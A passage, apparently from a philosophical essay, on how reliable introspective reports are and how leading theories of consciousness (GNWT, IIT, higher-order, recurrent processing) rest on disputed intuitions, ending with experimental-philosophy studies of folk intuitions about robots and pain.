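Schwitzgebel draws a general argument from cases like these, and he can make it without knowing which side is right:

1. Sincere and careful people give conflicting descriptions of some basic feature of their own experience.
2. If all the descriptions are correct, people's experiences differ as much as their descriptions do.
3. People's experiences don't differ that much.
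4. So some people are wrong about their own current experience.
5. They reached their judgements in the ordinary way and in good conditions, so the ordinary way of judging can go badly wrong even about basic features of experience.

An opponent can deny the third step and say that people do differ. Schwitzgebel replies that human variation usually has limits. Feet, for example, can be bony or fat, but they all have skin on the outside and a stout bone at the heel. If one person had a hundred degrees of visual clarity and another had two, he would expect their eyes or their scores on vision tests to differ. Bayne agrees that the two camps in the dispute about thinking don't seem to show the differences in behaviour or ability that Schwitzgebel would expect if their experiences differed.

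Differences in experience are easier to test for in vision than in thinking. Researchers know how to test whether someone can see detail in the periphery, but it isn't obvious what a distinctive experience of thinking should enable a person to do. If nobody knows what difference to look for, failing to notice one is weak evidence that none exists. Some large differences seem to exist, since some people see colours when they hear sounds and others report having no mental images. It would still be surprising if the philosophers at Santa Cruz had differed so deeply in their experience without any other sign of it.

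Another possibility is that people have similar experiences until they introspect. Perhaps looking for an experience of thinking strengthens it in some people and makes it fade in others, so everyone could be right about what they find. Schwitzgebel thinks this defence concedes too much, because it implies that introspection reveals little about experience when people aren't introspecting, which is most of the time. It also fits poorly with cases where people change their minds about the visual field, since they would have been right both times and wrong only in thinking that they had made a mistake. And psychologists who asked people to describe an experience just after it ended, so that introspecting couldn't alter it, found just as much disagreement. A defender could blame memory for that result, but memory errors would also be a reason to doubt that introspective reports are accurate.

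The dispute might instead be verbal, a possibility Bayne takes seriously in the case of thinking. Those who believe in a distinctive experience of thinking may apply the term "phenomenal consciousness" more widely than their opponents, who reserve it for states that resemble sensations. Both sides might then notice the same things in themselves and describe them differently. Schwitzgebel finds this idea appealing, but says it becomes less so when he thinks of the Prince of Wales and tries to tell whether the thought involves a distinctive experience. He finds that he is unsure about the experience as well as the word.

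His uncertainty is itself an introspective report, so it can't settle much. Bayne says only that the verbal explanation is at least as good as the alternative and needs more defence. He also concedes that introspection might fail as a scientific method even if this explanation is right, because researchers need people to agree on how to describe their experiences as well as to notice them correctly. The verbal explanation is less convincing for the visual field, where people say they were wrong, not that they had used a word differently.

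That leaves error as the best explanation of at least some of the disagreements, probably including the one about the visual field. The argument doesn't establish who is wrong, so a philosopher who uses it to dismiss her opponents' introspection has to accept that it casts the same doubt on her own. It also doesn't establish that most people are wrong. If the seventeen at Santa Cruz were right, about two thirds of the participants were right, which is better than chance but far worse than they would do when judging tables.

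### What people miss when they attend to something else

Experiments on inattentional blindness seem to be more direct evidence that people are mistaken about what they experience. In the best-known one, people count the passes in a basketball game, and about half fail to report a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the players. In related experiments on change blindness, two versions of a picture alternate with a blank screen between them, and people take surprisingly long to notice that a large object keeps changing.

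Peels replies that people who miss such changes are wrong about the world, not about their experience. Someone who doesn't notice that a building in a picture has grown by a quarter is wrong about the picture, but she is right that it didn't seem to her to change. This is a good reply if she claims only that she saw no change, but it doesn't support the further claim that she experienced every part of the picture in full detail the whole time.

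Inattentional blindness is usually interpreted as showing that people have no awareness of the object they miss. Supporters of GNWT, among others, have cited it as evidence that consciousness requires attention. This interpretation depends on people's answers to a single question about whether they noticed anything unusual. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, using five experiments with more than 25,000 people.

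In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared to one side for a fifth of a second. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This result could arise if about 27% of them knew the side and the rest guessed, or if most of them had a little information.

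Some of these people may have been unsure of themselves. In a larger experiment, Nartker and colleagues therefore asked people how confident they were and separately analyzed the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. As a group, these people still chose the correct side roughly 60% of the time, which is better than chance.

The researchers also wanted to know whether people were reluctant to say yes. In three of the experiments they showed some people no extra object but asked the same question, which let them separate two things. *Sensitivity* is how well people's answers distinguish trials with an object from trials without one. *Bias* is a general leaning towards yes or no. If *H* is the proportion who say yes when there is an object and *F* is the proportion who say yes when there isn't, the standard measures are

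*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) for sensitivity, and

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] for bias,

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. In the last experiment *H* was about 0.71 and *F* about 0.073, which gives *z*-values of 0.55 and −1.45. Sensitivity was therefore about 2.0 and bias about 0.45. An unbiased group would have a bias of zero, and a positive value means that people leaned towards saying no.

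People may have leaned towards saying they had noticed nothing for ordinary reasons, such as doubting that what they saw counted as unusual or worrying that noticing it would suggest they had neglected their task. They leaned the same way when the unexpected object moved across the screen for five seconds. In the last experiment, people who said they had missed such an object still did better than chance on its colour and shape, but only by a few percentage points, and they did no better than chance on which side it was on.

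These results show that a group of people who deny noticing something can still have information about it. They don't show that those people consciously saw it, since information that a person doesn't experience can also improve her guesses. Nartker and colleagues say only that their findings are consistent with partial awareness. One of the journal's reviewers called their conclusion "modest but important" and connected it to poor methods of collecting reports after the event. Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, also asks whether people fail to experience the object or experience it and then forget. It is hard to find out which happened by questioning people after the object has gone.

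Peels discusses an earlier experiment in which people's reports were even harder to interpret. The psychologist Anthony Marcel asked people to blink, press a button and speak to report whether a faint light had come on. On the same trial, people often answered yes with a blink and no with the button. Their spoken answers were the least accurate. In the early trials, they said yes aloud on 55% of the trials with a light and 43% of those without one. When Marcel told people just to guess, they did much better, and they said yes aloud on 80% of the trials with a light and 25% of those without one.

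Peels answers that the light was very faint and that any way of forming beliefs will fail if the conditions are hard enough. He also suggests that preparing to answer in a certain way may affect whether a person experiences the light at all. The first answer is reasonable. The second is harder to accept because, on trials where people gave conflicting answers, it seems to imply that the same person both experienced the light and didn't. Marcel thought the results might cast doubt on the idea of a single conscious observer in each person. Peels leaves that question open, but giving up the idea of a single observer is a lot to accept in order to defend the accuracy of the reports.

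In the experiments on inattentional blindness, people seem to report less than they saw, but when they describe a desk, they claim to see more of it clearly than they can. Researchers therefore can't correct for these errors by assuming that everyone exaggerates or that everyone is too cautious.

### How far the hard cases generalise

Some of the evidence that critics cite concerns memory rather than introspection. In a 1942 survey, 29% of people said they dreamed in colour, compared with 81% in a survey Schwitzgebel carried out in 2003. He doubts that dreams changed when films went from black and white to colour, and concludes that many people were wrong about their dreams. Peels replies that people answering a questionnaire rely on memory, often of dreams from long ago. In a 1962 study, researchers woke people during REM sleep, when vivid dreams are common, and the sleepers described colour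 in 83% of their dreams.

Peels says something similar about echolocation. Blindfolded sighted people can use echoes to judge roughly how far away a wall is, although most people would deny that they can. But someone who denies it is expressing a general belief about her abilities, rather than attending to what she hears as she walks towards a wall and misdescribing it. Peels is right that neither case shows an error about present experience, at least if introspection covers only current and just-past experience.

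Bayne asks why anyone should generalise from the remaining cases, which are the visual field, emotion and thought. He accepts Schwitzgebel's complaint about optimists who rely only on vivid pains and bright colours, but says that relying only on the hard cases is no fairer. He argues that people's introspective judgements usually fit with what they can see and do, and that this should count in introspection's favour if a poor fit counts against it. He concludes that introspection is reliable about some things and unreliable about others, and that philosophers should try to explain the difference.

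Schwitzgebel considers a related objection, that he has pushed introspection past its limits. On this view, failing under those conditions doesn't make introspection unreliable, just as overheating at 120 miles an hour doesn't make a family car unreliable. He answers that introspection ought to reveal things like the overall clarity of vision and the bodily side of emotion. People describe them with confidence, and he sees no sign that they use a different process from the one they use to describe a pain. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to exclude the hard cases by definition, but it doesn't establish an overall error rate, which depends on how many easy and hard questions we include.

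Bayne offers a partial explanation of why some questions are easy. When someone looks at a tomato and judges that she is having an experience of something red, she is also disposed to judge that there is a red tomato in front of her. He calls the judgement about her experience *scaffolded*, because a judgement about the world supports it. If she only imagines a tomato, her judgement about the image has no such support, and he calls it *freestanding*. Bayne suggests that scaffolded judgements are usually more secure, because people can check them against what they know about the world.

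The distinction helps in judging which reports can bear on a theory. The volunteer's judgement that she experienced a K is scaffolded by her judgement that there was a K on the screen. Nothing comparable on the screen supports a judgement that her thoughts have an experience of their own, or that her anger is more than a set of bodily feelings. Many of the disputed claims about consciousness are freestanding in this way. Bayne calls his proposal a small part of a larger account. Scaffolding may also hide mistakes because, as Schwitzgebel observed about his burrito, someone who knows what is in front of her may simply infer what her experience must be like.

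Ramm, by contrast, argues that introspection has no special defect. He attributes most of the errors to limits on attention, memory and concepts, which also affect judgements about the world. People can keep only about four items in mind at once, which makes it as hard to count the spots on an imagined hen as on a real one seen briefly. The patterns people see behind closed eyelids are difficult to describe, but so is a firework display. He also argues that people use the same attention for their experiences and their surroundings, which is why someone absorbed in her thoughts may walk into a lamp post.

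If Ramm is right, introspection is not a broken instrument. But he allows that people may still be wrong about their experiences more often than about the world, because thoughts and emotions change quickly and people get little practice at describing them. For researchers who want to use introspective reports as evidence, the number of errors matters more than their source. Errors about the world are also easier to check, since people can go back and count the spots on a real hen. Ramm's account does help researchers pick out the better reports, which should concern stable, intense experiences that the person attends to closely and has suitable concepts for.

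In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, the philosopher Declan Smithies grants Schwitzgebel's claim that people make many errors but still thinks introspection is special. Perception can mislead someone who does everything right, because in a perfect illusion her senses give her good reason to believe something false. Smithies holds that introspection can't mislead her in this way, because the experience itself justifies her belief that she is having it. On his view, people who go wrong have failed to use the justification they had.

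On Smithies's view, the person who expects a burn and briefly mistakes a cold sensation for a hot one has good reason to believe that she feels cold, but fails to respond to it. If his theory of justification is correct, this preserves a difference between introspection and perception, but it doesn't help people who disagree. If one person says that she feels her feet in her shoes all day and another says that she doesn't, Smithies's theory implies that each has the justification she needs to be right about herself. But he accepts that they may be unable to use it, and says that the most reasonable response by ordinary standards may then be to withhold judgement.

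## How theories of consciousness rest on conflicting intuitions

The disagreements in the last section matter more because the leading theories of consciousness take sides on them. The theories differ over how much people experience at once, what all experiences have in common, and whether people are aware of every experience they have. Critics also accuse most of them of mistakenly assuming that experience flows in a stream.

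### Seeing more letters than one can name

People who see a dozen letters for a fraction of a second can usually name about four, but often insist that they saw more. Psychologists had noticed this by the 1880s. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, pointed out that asking people what they saw doesn't help, because they would have to report things they have already forgotten.

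Sperling showed five observers arrays of letters for a twentieth of a second and asked them to write down every letter. With arrays of six or more, they got about 4.3 right on average, and lengthening the flash to half a second made no difference. He then asked for only one row at a time. In the hardest version, the array had three rows of four letters and digits. As the flash ended, a high, middle or low tone told the observers which row to write down. They couldn't know in advance which row it would be, so their score on that row was a fair sample of what they could have reported from any of them, much as a few exam questions sample what a student knows. They got about three of the four characters right, and Sperling multiplied by the number of rows:

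3 rows × 3.04 characters per row ≈ 9.1 characters available.

That is more than twice what they could write down when he asked for all twelve characters. But when the tone came a second late, accuracy fell to 38%, or about 4.6 characters.

In 2003, Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme got a similar result with rectangles, which Cova, Gaillard and Kammerer describe in *Is the phenomenological overflow argument really supported by subjective reports?* People saw eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank, then eight rectangles again, and had to say whether one of them had changed orientation. If a line marked the relevant rectangle only in the second display, people could keep track of about four. If the line appeared during the blank, after the first display had gone, they did almost as well as if the line had been there from the start.

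Ned Block infers that people experience all or nearly all of the letters as specific letters. On his view, the tone only determines which ones enter working memory, where people can use and report them. Experience would then contain more than people can access at once, a claim philosophers call overflow.

If Block is right, GNWT faces a serious problem as a theory of phenomenal consciousness. It equates what a person experiences with what her brain broadcasts, which could not include nine letters in full detail. Stanislas Dehaene accepts the consequence that experience is sparse. Lamme's recurrent processing theory could accommodate all nine letters, since signals passing back and forth within the visual areas might carry them without any wider broadcast.

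Defenders of GNWT agree that the brain briefly stores information about most of the letters, but they say that this store is unconscious and that a letter becomes conscious only when the tone leads the person to access it. Before that, she might experience only fragments of letters, as Sid Kouider, Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues proposed in 2010, or she might experience letters in general without experiencing any particular ones. On either account, she mistakenly judges that she saw the whole array in detail because she has some information about every part of it and expects the rest to match.

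Block's explanation and its rivals predict the same scores, so Block appeals to what people say. They report seeing all the letters, and he argues that we shouldn't conclude they are under an illusion about their own experience without good evidence.

De Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider looked for such evidence in *Perceptual illusions in brief visual presentations*. They put pseudo-letters, which are letter-like shapes, into the parts of the array that people didn't have to report. People still felt they had seen only letters. *"Normal" Hallucinations and Attention* describes another variant, in which Arien Mack and colleagues asked people on most trials about four circles in the corners of the screen and occasionally about letters in the middle. On the 101st trial, they left the letters out without warning. A tone directed people to the circles, but the experimenters then asked for the letters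 as well, and most people entered some letters.

The second result is weaker, because someone who has repeatedly entered letters on request may well do so again without thinking that she saw any. The first result doesn't refute Block either. *An embarrassment of richnesses* distinguishes sensory content, such as colour and shape, from higher-level content, such as what an object is, and argues that people who miss a change or an unexpected object may lack only the second. Similarly, people might have experienced the exact shape of each pseudo-letter without having time to notice that it wasn't a letter. But they wrongly felt sure that they had seen only letters, so their feeling of having seen a full array of letters is poor evidence that they experienced each one.

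Phillips, in *Perception and Iconic Memory*, raises a different problem, which concerns Sperling's multiplication. To add up the rows, Block must assume that a person who heard the high tone and reported the top row would have experienced those same letters if she had heard the low tone instead. Later events can change how people experience earlier ones, so this assumption may be false, even though it seems obvious because the letters had gone before the tone sounded. In one experiment that Phillips cites, people saw a tilted line for 50 milliseconds and then a picture that could be seen as either two faces or a vase. When they saw the area where the line had been as background, the picture interfered most with their perception of the line if it appeared some 600 milliseconds after the line did. Sperling's tone helps only if it sounds within about 300 milliseconds. Sounds can also affect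 vision, such as how people see two dots move.

The high tone might cause the person to experience the top row in detail, and the low tone might cause her to experience the bottom row instead. Adding the rows together would then count letters that nobody experienced on the same occasion. Phillips claims only that Block hasn't ruled this out. He accepts that the argument doesn't work against the experiment with rectangles, but he thinks that experiment fails to establish overflow for other reasons.

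Few researchers had checked what people in these experiments say about their experience. When Cova and colleagues traced the citations, they found only anecdotes, a 1988 book by Bernard Baars, two papers by Sperling and some articles from the earliest days of psychology, so they repeated both experiments and collected reports with questionnaires and interviews. The descriptions varied, and most didn't support overflow. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* notes that people who could choose an answer between seeing everything and seeing nothing tended to report partial or generic experiences. It also cites evidence that people can tell during a task that they see less detail away from the centre. This fits Tim Bayne's suggestion that people describe the edges of vision better in the moment than in general.

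These findings weaken Block's argument more than his conclusion. He wanted to take reports at face value, but when researchers collected them carefully, most didn't support his argument. Lamme's theory doesn't depend on reports in this way, because it holds that people can have an experience even if they firmly deny it. He could therefore say that the participants experienced more than they reported. But it would be inconsistent to trust people who say they saw everything and dismiss those who say they didn't.

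Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, suggest a compromise. They think that experience can't overflow access, because information a person can't use at all isn't conscious. But people can have access to a letter without reporting it, because they may forget it or run out of time before they can name it. If someone names four letters and insists that her experience was rich, the first report doesn't refute the second, and researchers have to explain both. GNWT can therefore allow for richer experience than full reports suggest, if the brain can broadcast more than people manage to say.

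### Turning features of experience into axioms

IIT depends on introspection more openly than any other leading theory. Its supporters begin with the claim that experience exists, which Descartes would have accepted, and say that they know this immediately, without inference. They state the essential features of experience as five axioms and pair each with a postulate, the matching requirement on a physical system. Negro's *Can the Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness from Consciousness Itself?* sets the axioms and postulates side by side, roughly as follows.

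| Axiom | What it says about every experience | What it requires of a physical system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic existence | It exists from the perspective of the one who has it | The system has causal power over itself |
| Composition | It is structured and contains distinctions | The system is structured |
| Information | It is specific, this experience and not another | The system's present state constrains its past and future states in a specific way |
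| Integration | It is unified and can't be divided | The system generates information that its parts don't generate separately |
| Exclusion | It is definite, with borders in space and time | The system generates only one irreducible cause-effect repertoire |

Suppose a volunteer sees a K to the left of a dot. According to IIT's fourth axiom, she has one experience of the K beside the dot, not separate experiences of each. The matching requirement for a system is that it can't be split without loss. If a neuroscientist could cut it in two and each half went on affecting itself exactly as before, the whole would have no integrated information beyond that of the halves. IIT's mathematics measures how much the least damaging cut would destroy, and Φ^max is the value for the system that scores highest. Supporters say that Φ^max measures consciousness because they derived it from consciousness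 itself.

Critics have attacked both the axioms and the step from the axioms to the mathematics. Bayne argued in 2018 that some of the supposedly essential features of experience aren't essential, and Negro notes that others think the axioms leave some out. The axiom that experience has definite borders is especially hard to call self-evident. People disagree about whether they feel their feet in their shoes all day, and reflecting doesn't show them where the border of their experience lies.

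A supporter can answer that experience may have a definite border even if nobody can say where it is. That is true, but then the axiom is no longer something people find by examining their experience. Supporters would need another reason to believe the border exists.

According to Negro, IIT relies on something like the acquaintance view that Brie Gertler defends. On this reading, IIT takes experience itself, which a person is directly in contact with, as its basic data, rather than reports or beliefs about experience. If that is right, IIT avoids the dispute about how far reports can be trusted. Negro adds that even illusionists seem to accept that experience exists, if this means only that people have a subjective perspective.

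But acquaintance can't easily support the axioms. At best it gives someone knowledge of the experience she is having now, whereas the axioms are about every conceivable experience, including those of bats and of people in deep meditation. She also has to describe her experience in words such as "unified" and "definite", and people can misclassify their experience even if they can't be wrong that it is *like this*.

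Negro sets these objections aside and asks whether the axioms, if all true, would support IIT's mathematics. Supporters infer the requirements as the best explanation of each feature, and don't claim to deduce them from the axioms, so they need to show that other explanations are worse. Negro argues that they haven't given enough information for anyone to judge whether the alternatives are worse.

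IIT attributes the unity of experience to integrated information, but a defender of GNWT might attribute it to the brain broadcasting a single coherent interpretation of a scene at a time. We can't use introspection to decide between these explanations, because experience would seem unified either way. Similarly, if experience has borders, it doesn't obviously follow that the system with the most integrated information sets them.

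Supporters of IIT have replied that each requirement only has to be a "good enough" explanation. Negro doesn't think this helps, because they still treat each requirement as the only explanation. He does defend them against the charge of circularity, which is that they use experience as evidence for a structure that is then supposed to explain experience. Many good explanations work that way. A burst pipe explains a puddle on the kitchen floor, and the puddle may be the only evidence that the pipe has burst. But a leaking roof would also explain the puddle, and IIT's supporters likewise still have to rule out other explanations of experience.

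Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) also point to facts about the brain that the theory is meant to explain, such as why the cerebellum doesn't seem to contribute directly to consciousness, and why people lose consciousness in deep sleep even though their neurons remain active. Explaining these facts would give even someone who doubts the axioms a reason to accept IIT, though critics dispute how well anyone can test it. If IIT succeeded on those grounds, its success would support the axioms, rather than the axioms supporting the theory.

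### Whether consciousness is a stream

William James wrote in 1890 that consciousness flows and doesn't appear to itself "chopped up in bits". He called the stream of consciousness the ultimate fact for psychology. He quoted Shadworth Hodgson's description of consciousness as a constant succession of feelings, and thought that nobody could protest against it.

Blackmore (2002), in *There is no stream of consciousness*, quotes this remark and objects to it. She denies that there is a single, continuous sequence of detailed experiences, though not that people are conscious. She also denies that the question of what someone was conscious of at a given moment always has an answer.

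Her argument against the detail starts from change blindness. In one study she describes, an experimenter stopped pedestrians at Cornell University to ask for directions. Two men carrying a door walked between them, and one of the men swapped places with the experimenter behind the door. Only half of the pedestrians noticed that they were talking to someone else. When other researchers asked people whether they would notice such changes, most greatly overestimated their chances.

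This is good evidence that people keep less information from one glance to the next than they suppose, but not that people experience little detail in each glance. Blackmore reports that Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, who carried out the study with the door, think people have a rich experience each time their eyes settle and then keep only the gist. She says it isn't clear which interpretation is correct, but then concludes that no rich visual picture exists for theories to explain. If Simons and Levin are right, that picture does exist, though it doesn't last.

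Blackmore also argues that conscious experiences don't occur in a definite sequence. In one example, someone who is reading becomes aware that a clock is striking. She hadn't noticed it before, but she remembers that it has already struck four times and feels as though she had been hearing it all along. Lamme could say that she was conscious of the first stroke when it happened but hadn't attended to it. A defender of GNWT could say that her brain stored the sound unconsciously and broadcast it later. Blackmore thinks both are wrong because the question of whether she was conscious of the first stroke when it happened has no answer. Following Dennett, Blackmore holds that many processes go on in the brain at once, and that none of them is in or out of consciousness until something, such as a question, prompts the brain to put together a story about what the person was just experiencing.

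No experiment seems able to settle this. The reader's memory of the strokes is the same on all three accounts, and Blackmore would count any attempt to find out what the reader was hearing earlier as one of the prompts that create the story. But failing to find an answer doesn't show that there isn't one. People can't say how many hairs they had on their heads last Tuesday, but there was a number. Blackmore needs a further argument that experience is different. Her best one is that anyone who believes in the stream has to explain how some brain processes "enter" consciousness and others don't, and nobody has done so.

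Blackmore also asks readers to look for themselves. For years she had her students ask "Am I conscious now?" as often as they could. They usually found that they were, but became less sure whether they had been a moment earlier. After years of practice, she no longer seems to experience a stream of vision. This is an introspective report like James's, from someone with a theory to defend, and she admits that she may have invented a delusion of her own. Long practice doesn't guarantee agreement. The philosophers of the Abhidharma, an early Buddhist tradition that drew on meditation, compared thought to a river, as James did. But *Is Consciousness a "Stream"?* explains that they thought awareness comes in discrete moments, whereas James thought that people experience it as continuous even across gaps.

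Some recent evidence also suggests that perception is less continuous than it seems. *It's Not a 'Stream' of Consciousness*, an article in The New York Times, argues that people perceive the world in rhythmic pulses, so the stream is an illusion. But a brain that samples the world in pulses could still produce an experience without gaps, just as a film made of still pictures looks continuous. James described how experience seems, so evidence about the timing of perception contradicts him only if experience must have the same rhythm as the processes that produce it.

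The dispute affects research on the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with being conscious of something. Scientists usually look for them by comparing activity when a person is conscious of, say, a face with activity when she sees the same face without being conscious of it. If there isn't always a fact about whether she was conscious of the face, some of these comparisons sort the trials into groups that don't exist. Blackmore drew this conclusion in 2002 and called theories such as global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) "doomed".

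The philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts make a related argument in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026). They argue that the field has reached an impasse because of the common-sense assumption that waking life consists of a stream of conscious representations. They suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with offbeat notes and uneven rhythms. Other researchers attribute the search's failure to meet optimistic predictions to shifting definitions, imprecise measurements or the gap between objective science and subjective experience.

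Slow progress alone doesn't support this diagnosis, since any of the other causes could produce it too. The proposal would gain support if it led to experiments that made sense of data the usual assumption can't explain. It needn't be as radical as Blackmore's. The experiences in an uneven series could still be real, and there could be a fact about when each one occurred. Pitts also worked with Liad Mudrik and Nathan Faivre on the paper that keeps the distinction between conscious and unconscious processing and suggests studying how successive cycles of experience combine over time.

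### Whether people are aware of every conscious state

Higher-order theories start from the intuition that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. Frontiers in Science's *Understanding consciousness could change what it means to be human* (2025) connects the theories with this intuition. It may seem too obvious to need defending, since a pain that someone isn't aware of at all doesn't seem to hurt her. Because of this intuition, the theories require a second representation of the mental state.

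Many people have the opposite intuition, that someone can have a conscious experience without being aware of having it. Someone notices that her refrigerator has stopped humming, and feels that she had been hearing the hum for an hour without being aware of it. A person absorbed in a film seems to have vivid experiences without giving any thought to her own mind. On Lamme's theory, signals within the visual areas are enough for her to see the film consciously, without a second representation of her seeing. Supporters of IIT agree that experience doesn't require attention or thought.

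Higher-order theorists have an answer to the film example. The second representation needn't be a deliberate thought, and in some versions of the theory it is only an automatic signal of how reliable the first one is. The viewer could have that signal while paying no attention to herself. This makes the theory more plausible but weakens its link to the original conviction. When people say they must be aware of their pains, they probably don't mean that some part of the brain is tracking how reliable its own signals are.

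The refrigerator case is harder for both sides. If the person was hearing the hum, she had an experience she wasn't aware of. If she wasn't, she is mistaken in feeling that she had been. She can't settle the matter by listening for the hum next time, because then she will be aware of it.

Overflow raises the same question, and higher-order theorists were among Block's early critics. According to Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, David Rosenthal replied that experience always involves some cognitive access to it. Joseph Levine agreed that a conscious state must be accessible to the person in some sense, but thought it might not have to be accessible to the processes that produce reports. If Levine is right, someone might be aware of all the letters in Sperling's array and still be unable to name them.

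Higher-order theories can also explain the impression of richness without calling it an illusion. On some versions, what an experience is like depends on how the mind represents it. If a person's mind represents the edges of her vision as sharp, her experience there is sharp, even though her visual system has little detail about those areas. Kouider and colleagues would say she is wrong about her experience. An experimenter could measure everything she can detect at the edges of her vision, record everything she says, and still not know which description is right.

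How much data can help depends on how researchers interpret people's denials that they saw something. Higher-order theorists point to cases in which people do equally well at a task but differ in whether they say they saw anything. They take this to show that consciousness depends on more than the visual information that guides performance. Lamme can accept the results and say that the people differed only in their access to an experience they all had. Denials are also hard to interpret in Nartker and colleagues' experiments, where people who denied noticing a line still guessed its position better than chance.

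Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues want to end this dispute by changing what the word "consciousness" applies to. They propose that information is conscious only if it has the right form to feel like something and the person's mind can also access it. The unnoticed hum would be unconscious until the person noticed it. They say this is more than a new label because it would lead researchers to ask separately what gives information the right form and what makes it accessible, and to combine theories that each answer only one of these questions. That may be a useful way to organise research, but anyone who believes she was hearing the refrigerator before she noticed it will think the definition rules out her view without showing it is false.

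### What the theorists think they are explaining

At the 2022 debate between supporters of these four theories, the organisers asked each speaker what their theory was supposed to explain and what results might change their mind. Anil Seth, who couldn't attend, later added a statement on predictive processing, the theory that experience is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Mudrik and colleagues found more controversy than agreement, even about what consciousness is, how to tell whether a state is conscious and what a theory of consciousness has to do.

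In their own summaries, the theorists already disagree about what a theory of consciousness should explain. Dehaene wants to explain any experience that people can report, along with the difference between processes that need consciousness and those that don't. Lamme includes the richness of perception among the things to explain. Stephen Fleming, who spoke for higher-order theories, includes people's inner awareness of their own minds. Melanie Boly, who spoke for IIT, wants to explain why consciousness is present at all, why space feels extended, and why time feels as if it flows.

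Some of these lists already include the disputed intuitions. GNWT implies that experience is sparse, so if experience really is rich, the theory has failed to explain that richness. But if people only *judge* their experience to be rich, GNWT needs to explain a judgement, which is the kind of thing it explains well. Likewise, most people feel that time flows, but Blackmore would ask Boly to explain why they think it does.

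The theorists also disagree about what an explanation of consciousness should identify. Dehaene, Lamme and Fleming look for something the brain does, such as broadcasting information, organising what people see or monitoring itself. Boly holds that an experience is a cause-effect structure, not a process or a function, so even a complete account of what the brain does would leave out what she wants to explain.

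Mudrik and colleagues say that if the theories are about different things, researchers looking for a unified theory are likely to fail and should first work out what each theory covers. They also cite a 2022 analysis of published experiments, which found that the methods researchers chose were enough to predict which theory their study would support, regardless of the results.

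## Whether people share the intuitions philosophers rely on

The disputes so far have mostly been about what experience is like, such as how sharp or continuous it is. Philosophers also rely on intuitions about what experience *is*. Many are convinced that it can't be physical. Some find it easy to imagine a zombie, a being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but feels nothing. People who have never read any philosophy may be sure that a rabbit is conscious and a robot isn't.

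If nearly everyone shares these intuitions, they may come from something all conscious people have in common, but if only some philosophers share them, training or culture is a more likely source. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) assumes that they are widespread but calls this an empirical question on which there was surprisingly little research. Professional philosophers don't agree about them. In a survey Chalmers carried out with David Bourget, 56% accepted that the mind is physical and 27% rejected it. Just over half thought that zombies were either inconceivable or conceivable but impossible. However, the survey recorded considered opinions, and a philosopher who accepts physicalism may still have the intuition that the mind is not physical.

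### Whether a robot can see red

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009), Sytsma and Machery compared philosophers with people who had little or no training in philosophy. They asked both groups about a simple robot called Jimmy, which didn't look human. In one scenario, Jimmy has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms, and moves a box of the requested colour. Most philosophers denied that Jimmy could see red or feel pain. Untrained people also tended to deny that it felt pain, but they generally agreed that it saw red.

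Philosophers often say that anyone can tell from their own experience that seeing red and feeling pain both have a felt quality. If so, untrained people should have treated the two alike. Because they didn't, Sytsma and Machery concluded that the existence of phenomenal consciousness isn't obvious from first-person experience. In a later exchange, they argued in *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions* (2012) that this undermines a common reason for believing in the hard problem.

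Sytsma and Machery first thought people were sorting mental states by whether the states are pleasant or unpleasant. Sytsma later doubted this, and now suggests that people think of colours and pains as qualities out in the world, and so judge that the robot Jimmy has red in front of it to see but no pain to feel.

Chalmers's simpler explanation is that words like "see" can describe either what a system does or what it experiences, while "pain" is more likely to suggest an experience. People may have meant only that the robot detected the colour. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols tested this by letting people tick any of several statements, including "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy saw green". Only 7 of 25 people (28%) ticked "saw green" for the robot, compared with 16 of 28 (57%) for a human called Timmy.

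Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, replied that something must be wrong with a questionnaire on which barely half of respondents agree that a normal human saw the colour he had just picked out. He repeated the study with more people, none of whom had much training in philosophy, and 42% ticked "saw blue" for the robot. When he changed the statement to "saw the blue box", to match the other options, slightly more than half ticked it. A majority also ticked it when he moved that statement to the top of the list, and when he removed "detected".

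The share of people who said that the robot saw something rose from about a quarter to a majority, although the robot did the same thing each time. Sytsma takes the later results to show that people do attribute seeing to the robot. But he also thinks people treat "see" and "detect" as synonyms in this context. If they do, someone who ticks "saw the blue box" may mean only that the robot picked out the right box, which is what his critics suspected.

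Even if "see" isn't ambiguous, the finding may also show less than Sytsma and Machery wanted. A person could know what pain and red are like without having put them in one category. Chalmers takes no position on whether people have the general concept of phenomenal consciousness, but he thinks most have concepts of particular experiences. Those are enough to raise some of the most common puzzles, such as whether your experience of green might be like my experience of red.

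### Whether pain is just brain activity

Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, avoided the trouble with "see" by asking about pain. He recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. They read that neuroscientists had found activity in a brain region, the dorsal posterior insula, whenever people feel pain, and that the location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They then rated how much they agreed that the feeling of pain "is just" this activity and that the activity fully explains the properties of pain. They also answered matching questions about water and H2O.

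Most people agreed with both statements about pain, and on average they agreed about as strongly as they did about water. To check whether the story had influenced their answers, Díaz ran a second study in which some people read only half of the story or none of it, which made no significant difference. In a third study, he tried to bring out the philosophers' intuition by telling people that pain is subjective and brain activity objective, that the relationship between them had been debated for centuries, and that it was still controversial whether they were the same thing.

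| What people read first | Agreed that pain is just brain activity | Agreed that brain activity fully explains pain |
| --- | --- | --- |
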